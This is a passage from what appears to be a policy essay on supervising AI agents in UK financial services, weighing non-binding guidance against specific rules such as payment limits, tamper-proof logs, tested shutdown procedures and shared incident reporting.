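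Good arguments support this position. Technology changes faster than rules do, and the draft is an example. The FSB's advice on synthetic employees lasted only four months. If a regulator had written it into law during that time, firms might still be creating personnel files for software. A rule for agents would also have to define an agent, and firms could avoid the rule by designing or describing their products differently.

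Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, finds the practices clear but objects that a non-binding menu can't be enforced and doesn't set specific expectations. The FCA's experience partly supports this view. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) presents examples of good and poor practice from its work with firms. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, some firms had deployed AI tools before setting up clear governance. When risks emerged, these firms had no clear way to raise problems or challenge decisions. They were already subject to general principles, which evidently hadn't been enough to prevent this. The FCA didn't publish how many firms had this problem, so it could be common or confined to a few.

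Suppliers and tool developers can change an agent at any time, but traditional model checks are designed for systems that change only when the bank retrains them. An annual review could therefore examine a system quite different from the one the bank used for most of the year. One solution is to list the events that trigger a new assessment, such as a new model version, tool or data source.

Rules can be specific without naming a technology. For example, a supervisor could require any system that moves customers' money without a person's approval to have a limit on total payments, a log it can't alter, and a shutdown procedure that the firm has timed in an exercise. The rule would cover a refund agent, an old script and whatever replaces them, and firms couldn't avoid it by relabeling an agent as an assistant. It wouldn't cover an agent that only drafts letters, which poses less risk to customers'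 money but may still need privacy controls.

This would meet much of Better Markets' objection without requiring a definition of an agent. Industry might still object to the cost, especially for small firms, and the right limits and shutdown time would differ between a refund and a bond trade. A supervisor could let each firm choose its own, then check that the firm had tested and could justify them.

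Better incident reports would help supervisors decide whether such a rule was strict enough. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company proposes that firms use a common system to classify incidents and near misses, including by the source of the failure and how the control or action failed. The £300 paid twice because of a misread record would then count as a model failure, while a £300 refund that a hurried employee approved could also count as a failure of human oversight. If such failures of oversight turned out to be common, supervisors would have good reason to stop accepting human approval as a sufficient safeguard.
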